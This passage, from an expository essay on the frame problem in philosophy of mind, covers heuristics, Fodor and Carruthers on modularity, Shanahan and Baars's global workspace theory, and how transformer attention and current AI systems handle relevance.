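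This works only if what comes to mind easily tends to be relevant. Sperber and Wilson think that evolution and learning have made it so. The sight of a snake, for example, brings to mind beliefs about snakes. But they say they have no theory of memory, so they don't explain in detail how someone remembers a remark about fish at the right moment.

### Deciding on one good reason

Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein's take-the-best heuristic is more exact. Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities is larger. If she recognises only one, she chooses it. If she recognises both, she goes through a list of cues, such as whether a city has a top-division football team, until she finds one that applies to only one of the cities. She then chooses that city without checking the remaining cues. The cues are listed in order of validity, which is how often the city with the cue is the larger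 one when the other city lacks it.

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a statistical method that weights every cue and adds up the results. They used twenty sets of real data, on subjects from school drop-out rates to the fertility of fish. The task was to say which of two items scored higher. They fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half. They also tested a method that tries cues in random order and another that counts the cues in favour of each item.

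| Method | Average number of cues consulted | Correct on the original half | Correct on the new half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Counting cues | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression did best on the original data but worse than take-the-best on the new data, even though it used about three times as many cues. Its weights had partly fitted accidental patterns that didn't recur. This is good evidence that ignoring information can reduce accuracy only slightly, and may even improve it.

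The success of the Take the Best heuristic is weaker evidence about the relevance problem, because the researchers had already chosen the cues. The order of the cues also takes work to learn. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's original study used 83 cities and nine cues, so working out the exact order would mean comparing 3,403 pairs of cities on each cue. Most everyday problems, such as finding the cause of a damp patch, don't come as a choice between two items with a short list of cues.

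### How to choose the right heuristic

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, Fodor objected that a thinker with many heuristics has to decide which one to use. That decision may depend on anything she believes, so it raises the relevance problem again. If she uses another heuristic to decide, she has to choose that one too, and so on without end.

The regress stops if some heuristics run without anyone choosing them. Carruthers mentions research on how disoriented children and other animals find their way. They look for a distant landmark first, then use the shape of their surroundings if there isn't one, and finally look for a nearby landmark. If this order is part of how the navigation system works, the child doesn't have to choose which heuristic to use. This answer is less convincing for unfamiliar problems, for which neither evolution nor experience has provided a routine.

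Fodor returned to heuristics in chapter 4 of *LOT 2* (2008), where he considered the advice to leave most beliefs alone unless the situation calls for a change. He objected that a thinker can't tell one situation from another without already knowing what is relevant. But a few superficial cues may be enough to identify a situation. Someone who sees balloons and a cake with candles can guess that she is at a birthday party without reviewing everything she knows. Such guesses will sometimes be wrong, but people make mistakes too.

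The regress therefore doesn't prove that heuristics can't work. The more serious difficulty is that a tractable search can still find the wrong things. A mind that consulted ten beliefs at random would be tractable but almost always useless. Saying that people stop when they have found something "good enough" doesn't explain how they recognise it, or why good candidates tend to come up early. Silenzi and Moro (2015) reviewed the evidence from cognitive psychology and concluded that heuristics can solve only one aspect of the frame problem, and only with restrictions.

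Fodor overstated the difficulty by asking for a guarantee that nothing relevant gets left out. People have no such guarantee, but they still do much better than chance. This must be partly because of how their memories are organised, not just the rules they use to search them.

### Sending thoughts to the right module

Fodor had another objection, often called the input problem. Some evolutionary psychologists think that people have a module for detecting cheats in social exchanges. Such a module should work only on exchanges, so something has to recognise an exchange first. Because exchanges have no distinctive look or sound, whatever recognises them has to process thoughts on many subjects, which makes it less specialised than the module. If several specialised mechanisms share the job, something has to direct thoughts to each of them.

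Carruthers treats the coordination of modules as an unsolved problem. He wants to avoid an executive that does all the intelligent work, since that would be central cognition under another name. He suggests that attention could direct the modules to useful information, and that some of their outputs might be more salient than others, as a loud noise is more salient than a quiet one. The modules would then behave as if something were coordinating them, although nothing would be. In *Moderately Massive Modularity* he calls this a "virtual executive", an idea he takes from Sperber's *In Defense of Massive Modularity* (2001).

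Salience explains less here than in perception, where a loud noise stands out whatever a person is thinking about. The neighbour's question about tropical fish was unremarkable when he asked it, and became important a month later because of a damp patch. Carruthers needs an account of how salience changes with the problem, and he admits that the idea "remains to be worked out".

### Whether the theory is still about modules

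Several critics thought that Carruthers had saved massive modularity by changing what it meant. Jesse Prinz argued in 2006 that systems like those Carruthers described were not really modules. Richard Samuels also pressed the defenders of massive modularity for a version that was both interesting and well supported. Robert Wilson (2008), in *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink*, called the result "Clayton's modularity", after a non-alcoholic drink marketed in Australia as a substitute for alcohol. He argued that if a module is little more than a component, massive modularity means little more than that the mind has many parts.

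Carruthers replied that the proposals about how the mind works matter more than the word "module". He also argued that even the weak thesis could be false. A mind might have a memory, for instance, without having a separate memory system that could break down while the rest went on working. Evidence from brain damage suggests that many human abilities can fail separately. He also cited Herbert Simon's story of two watchmakers, in which one builds each watch piece by piece and may have to start again after an interruption, while the other builds small units first and loses much less. Carruthers inferred that complex minds would also have evolved out of separable parts.

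Wilson accepted that such arguments give some support to massive modularity, but objected that most of the animal research Carruthers cites supports only a weak version. The weak version is also of limited use against Fodor. Carruthers came to define a module partly by its frugality, so calling a system a module assumes that it solves its problems with little computation but doesn't explain how.

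Carruthers has since moved further from the premise he once shared with Fodor. In a 2008 talk, *Massively Modular Models of Mind*, he said outright that modules need not be encapsulated. In 2016 he and Ryan Ogilvie argued that a person's goals and knowledge can influence even vision, Fodor's standard example of a module.

In *The Centered Mind*, Carruthers (2015) gives a theory of conscious thought that doesn't obviously depend on massive modularity. He argues that conscious thinking always uses sensory images, which attention keeps active in working memory, while beliefs, goals and decisions operate unconsciously. The theory still includes inner speech, as imagined sound. His more recent books are mainly about animal consciousness and human motivation, and it is unclear whether he would still call the mind massively modular.

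## Shanahan and Baars on parallel search and the global workspace

Fodor thought that a mental process can't finish in a realistic time if it may draw on everything a person believes, and Carruthers at first agreed. Murray Shanahan, who works on AI and robotics, and the psychologist Bernard Baars rejected this premise in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (2005). They argued that nobody had shown such unencapsulated processes to be infeasible, and they used global workspace theory, which Baars had proposed in 1988 as a theory of consciousness, to suggest how a brain could carry them out.

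### Why a large memory need not be a problem

Fodor wrote that the whole of a person's beliefs is "vastly too large a space to have to search" when she only wants to know whether to take an umbrella. Shanahan and Baars reply that, in complexity theory, whether a problem is tractable depends on how fast the number of steps grows as the input grows, not on size alone. A task that takes n² steps for n items is tractable, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps is not. For 50 items, the first takes 2,500 steps and the second takes more than a thousand trillion.

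Looking something up in an ordered index takes much less computation than either. Suppose a computer has a million names in alphabetical order. It compares the target name with the one in the middle, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. It needs about 20 comparisons, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. A billion names would need about 30. Shanahan and Baars also point to web search engines, which take a fraction of a second to find every page with given keywords among billions.

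Shanahan and Baars also considered whether the trouble might come from a limit of standard first-order logic: no procedure can determine, for every argument, whether the conclusion follows. But if thinking is logical inference, this limit also applies to the inferences inside Fodor's modules, which he considered unproblematic. So it can't be what makes central cognition special.

The argument refutes the claim that a mind with many beliefs must be too slow, but it doesn't show that everything a mind does with its beliefs is fast. Some beliefs matter only in combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of beliefs. Shanahan and Baars set aside conclusions that follow from a person's beliefs but that she hasn't yet drawn, because they think her ability to draw them is a separate question from how she selects relevant information. But the two are hard to separate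 when the relevant information is itself a conclusion she has yet to draw. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* points out that the general problem of choosing a rational action has special cases that are NP-hard or worse. As with Bayesian inference, the difficulty there comes from the task rather than the size of the memory.

### How the workspace selects information

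A brain doesn't keep its beliefs in an ordered index, so Shanahan and Baars needed another way to find the relevant ones. They thought Fodor had imagined a single central process that must search for whatever is relevant. In their architecture, many specialist processes offer information instead.

The specialists all run at the same time, each on a narrow job such as recognising one kind of shape. In one version that Shanahan and Baars mention, each specialist scores how relevant its information is to the current situation. A selector lets the specialist with the highest score put its information into the global workspace. The workspace broadcasts this information to all the specialists, which use it to compute new results and scores, and the cycle repeats. The workspace holds little at any moment, so its contents form a single train of thought, although each step comes from many parallel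 computations.

Shanahan and Baars give the example of a person who sees an elephant in an inkblot. In the view they attribute to Fodor, a central process would check whether the blot is a face, then whether it is a butterfly, and so on until it reached elephants. In the workspace model, a specialist for elephant shapes is always running. It responds strongly to this blot, wins access to the workspace, and makes the idea of an elephant available to the processes for memory and speech.

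According to Baars's theory, people are conscious of whatever the workspace broadcasts. Shanahan and Baars cite a 2001 brain-imaging study by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, in which words shown too briefly for people to notice activated only visual word areas. The same words activated much more of the brain when people saw them consciously. More recent evidence is mixed. In 2025, a large collaboration between supporters of rival theories published tests of Dehaene's neural version of the workspace theory and did not find some of the activity that the theory predicted in the front of the brain. These studies concern whether the brain broadcasts information and don't test whether it selects the right information to broadcast.

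Shanahan (2006), in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, built a version of the architecture for a simulated robot. He compared the workspace to a communications network, not to a place that stores information. The robot faces a green cylinder, with a red one and a blue one out of view on either side. It initially selects a right turn. Before it moves, the system predicts that this turn would bring the red cylinder into view, which it has learned to avoid. It then simulates a left turn, predicts that it would see the blue cylinder, which it has learned to favor, and turns left. The design works, but with only three objects and three possible actions, the robot hardly faces a relevance problem.

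### Retrieving analogies from memory

Shanahan and Baars chose analogy as their main test because Fodor had called it the purest case of isotropy. A good analogy connects subjects that previously seemed irrelevant to each other, as when physicists compared the atom to the solar system. Computer models of analogy usually divide the work into retrieval and mapping. The relevance problem arises in retrieval, which finds a promising case in memory. Mapping then matches the parts of that case to those of the current problem, such as the Sun to the nucleus.

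Paul Thagard and colleagues published a retrieval model called ARCS in 1990. It finds stored cases with similar concepts, then builds a network of constraints to judge how well each one fits. In the worst case, the time to build the network on an ordinary serial computer grows in proportion to

n² × m⁴

where n is the number of stored cases and m is the number of propositions in the largest. Going from a thousand cases to a million would multiply the time by a million. Shanahan and Baars concede that this is worrying and that ARCS gives them only modest support. It also weakens their complexity argument. ARCS is tractable in the technical sense, since n² × m⁴ is a polynomial, but it could still be far too slow for a mind with a large memory. Fodor's worry about sheer size was therefore not simply a confusion about what "intractable" means.

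MAC/FAC ("many are called, few are chosen"), by Kenneth Forbus, Dedre Gentner and Keith Law, does better. A quick, rough comparison first picks out a few promising cases, and a more careful one then checks whether their structure matches the problem. If every stored case has its own matcher, all the comparisons can happen at once, so the matching time depends on the size of the cases and not on how many there are. The total amount of work still grows with the memory, because a million cases need a million matchers. That is reasonable for a brain, which has tens of billions of neurons working in parallel. But Shanahan and Baars admit that other parallel designs would suit MAC/FAC just as well, so it is stronger evidence for parallel search than for the workspace.

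Shanahan and Baars find a closer match to the global workspace in LISA, a model by John Hummel and Keith Holyoak. LISA puts one proposition at a time into its working memory, and all of its long-term memory responds in parallel. This resembles the workspace's alternation between a single broadcast and many specialists. However, Hummel and Holyoak gave no formal analysis of how LISA's running time grows.

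People are not especially good at this kind of retrieval. In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. One answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of students thought of this unaided. About 30% did so if they had just read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads, and about 75% did after a hint to use the story. Most students who read the story remembered it but didn't notice that it was relevant, so a model of human retrieval need not be nearly as powerful as Fodor's examples from science suggest, though it still has to explain how some students made the connection without a hint.

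### What would make a specialist's score accurate

The inkblot is an easy case because it looks like an elephant, so a specialist can compute its score from the shape alone. A damp patch looks nothing like a neighbour's question about tropical fish. For the memory of that question to get a high score, some process seemingly has to work out that fish suggest an aquarium, that an aquarium holds water and that this one is upstairs. Those steps are most of the reasoning the theory was supposed to explain.

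Repeated broadcasts could connect distant ideas in small steps, so that no specialist has to represent the whole connection. If "water is coming from above" reaches the workspace first, a specialist that deals with people might respond with "my neighbour lives upstairs". Once the workspace has broadcast that, one more step could lead to the question about fish. However, the woman also remembers her neighbour's loud music, his new car and his views on parking, and the memory of his fish has to score higher than all of these. A specialist that always gave itself a high score would take over the workspace whatever she was thinking about. Parallel processing explains how a mind could compute a million scores quickly, but it doesn't explain why the right memory would score highest.

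Shanahan granted much of this in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the frame problem. He used search engines as an example there too, but to show the limits of fast indexing. A search engine can instantly find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin". The mystery is how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its task in the first place. Shanahan thus qualified the complexity argument, but he still included the global workspace architecture among the possible solutions.

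Chow (2013) argues in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?* that heuristics keep a search manageable but do not ensure that it finds the right things. The same is true of parallel search on its own.

*Naturalizing relevance realization* raises the more radical objection that nobody could list in advance all the features of the world that might turn out to be relevant. If so, no fixed set of specialists would be enough, but the set need not be fixed. A person who keeps fish, for example, might acquire a specialist for aquariums. The workspace theory therefore needs an account of learning, which Shanahan and Baars did not provide.

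### Whether relevance counts against the classical theory

Richard Samuels argued in *Classical Computationalism and the Many Problems of Cognitive Relevance* (2010) that critics had confused several different problems. Some of these problems arise only if people are much better at finding relevant information than they are. Others depend on mistaken ideas about what the classical theory requires. For example, classical models can work in parallel, so a classical mind need not examine its beliefs one at a time, as a critic might assume. Samuels regarded the remaining problem, explaining how people find relevant information as well as they do, as a hard research problem for every theory of the mind, and so not a reason to reject the classical one. In his 2018 survey, he still described relevance as of "genuine concern" to classical researchers, because it affects reasoning, planning and learning.

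Susan Schneider, who criticised the globality argument with Ludwig, also thinks that relevance is an empirical problem. In *The Central System as a Computational Engine*, a chapter of her 2011 book *The Language of Thought*, she uses the example of a chess program. The program can't examine every possible continuation of the game, so it needs shortcuts to find the moves worth considering. It therefore has a relevance problem, yet it is obviously computational. Schneider concludes that having such a problem doesn't show that a system isn't computational. She is right, but chess is easier than everyday life because the rules determine in advance everything that could matter.

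Schneider uses the global workspace to outline how the classical theory could deal with relevance. She notes that the workspace is neutral about whether thoughts are sentence-like symbols or patterns in a network. Classical theorists can therefore use it, but evidence for a workspace is not evidence for classical symbols.

Schneider also separates building a machine that finds what is relevant from explaining how people do it, since a machine might succeed by methods quite unlike the brain's. She used this distinction to argue that the failures of AI in the 1970s and 1980s were a poor reason to give up on computational psychology. It also limits what psychologists can now conclude from AI's successes.

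### How transformers weigh relevance

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In a step called attention, it computes how much each token should affect the interpretation of the others.

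For each token, the network computes three further lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of token i with the key of token j by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results, written qᵢ · kⱼ. The weight of token j for token i is then

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d)

where d is the length of the lists and the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens that token i can draw on. In most language models, these are token i itself and everything before it. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming too large, and the denominator makes the weights add up to 1. The output for token i is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ.

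Suppose a model is processing the word "tank", and the earlier words "fish", "neighbour" and "the" have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Considering only these words, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the text also contains "army", with a score of 3, the weight of "fish" falls to 0.24, even though its score hasn't changed. Although each score compares only two tokens, each weight depends on all of them. A transformer also repeats this step through many layers, so by the later layers the numbers for "fish" already reflect the words before it. This is another case of local operations producing a result that depends on the whole context.

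Attention in a transformer resembles the global workspace in that many comparisons happen in parallel and something like a relevance score determines which information is passed on. But it doesn't select a single winner, because each token receives its own mixture of information from the others.

Attention also shows one way to get accurate scores. During training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values to reduce the model's errors. The model thus learns what tends to be relevant without anyone writing rules for it, a step that Shanahan and Baars left out.

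Attention covers only the text the model is currently processing, and in its standard form the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. The model stores what it learned in training in its connection strengths, and it uses this knowledge without searching a list of stored sentences. Fodor's picture of a mind searching its beliefs doesn't fit such a system very well.

### How well current AI finds what is relevant

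Fodor used AI's poor record to show that the relevance problem was serious, and that record is out of date. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported a study, published that month in *Science*, that compared its diagnostic system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, so they had to decide what to find out. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

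Diagnosis is a clear example of abduction, because a doctor looks for the illness that best explains the symptoms. Almost any fact about a patient might matter, including a recent holiday or a pet. MAI-DxO's results are therefore strong evidence that a computer can do this kind of reasoning well. The cases were simulated and all medical, but medicine is much larger and less orderly than the small artificial worlds of the programs Fodor criticised.

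Irrelevant information still caused trouble for language models in 2025, when Kelly Hong, Anton Troynikov and Jeff Huber tested 18 of them in *Context Rot*. In one experiment, the models answered questions about a long record of conversations better when they received only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, than when they received the whole record of about 113,000 tokens. Yufeng Du and colleagues found in another 2025 study that longer inputs reduced performance by between 14% and 85%, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly. Performance fell even when the extra material was only blank space, so distraction can't be the whole explanation. Newer models may do better, and a gradual loss of accuracy is in any case very different from the paralysis of Dennett's third robot.

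Shoko Oka (2025) tested 13 language models directly on the frame problem by giving them a written task and scoring their answers on criteria such as how well they filtered information. Several of the commercial models consistently scored highly. This is weaker evidence than the medical results, because whoever writes a short description of a situation has already left out most of what is irrelevant. The models' training data probably also included a good deal of writing about the frame problem.

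### Human minds and classical symbols

None of these results shows that people find relevant information the way a transformer does. A language model learns from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while a person learns a great deal by acting and perceiving. To show that people use something like a transformer's attention, psychologists would need evidence about people, such as whether they make the same mistakes or slow down under the same conditions.

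It is also unclear whether transformers support the classical theory. Samuels counts connectionist models as non-classical, although simulations of them run on ordinary digital computers, as transformers do. His test is whether the process itself manipulates symbols that combine like the words of a sentence. A transformer converts words into lists of numbers and computes with those, and researchers disagree about how far the lists have a sentence-like structure. If they do, a classical theorist can say that the network implements symbols, as Schneider suggests the brain does. If they don't, Fodor may have been right to doubt that classical computation could produce abduction, but he was wrong to dismiss networks as hopeless.

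In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini argues that evidence about the nervous system rules out the classical form of Fodor's hypothesis for human beings and best supports a non-classical language of thought. On this view, people think in something like sentences, but the brain doesn't process them as a classical computer would.

Fodor also suggested that explaining abduction might require a new notion of computation. The engineers who built transformers didn't need one, because a Turing machine could carry out every step of a transformer's calculations, though very slowly.
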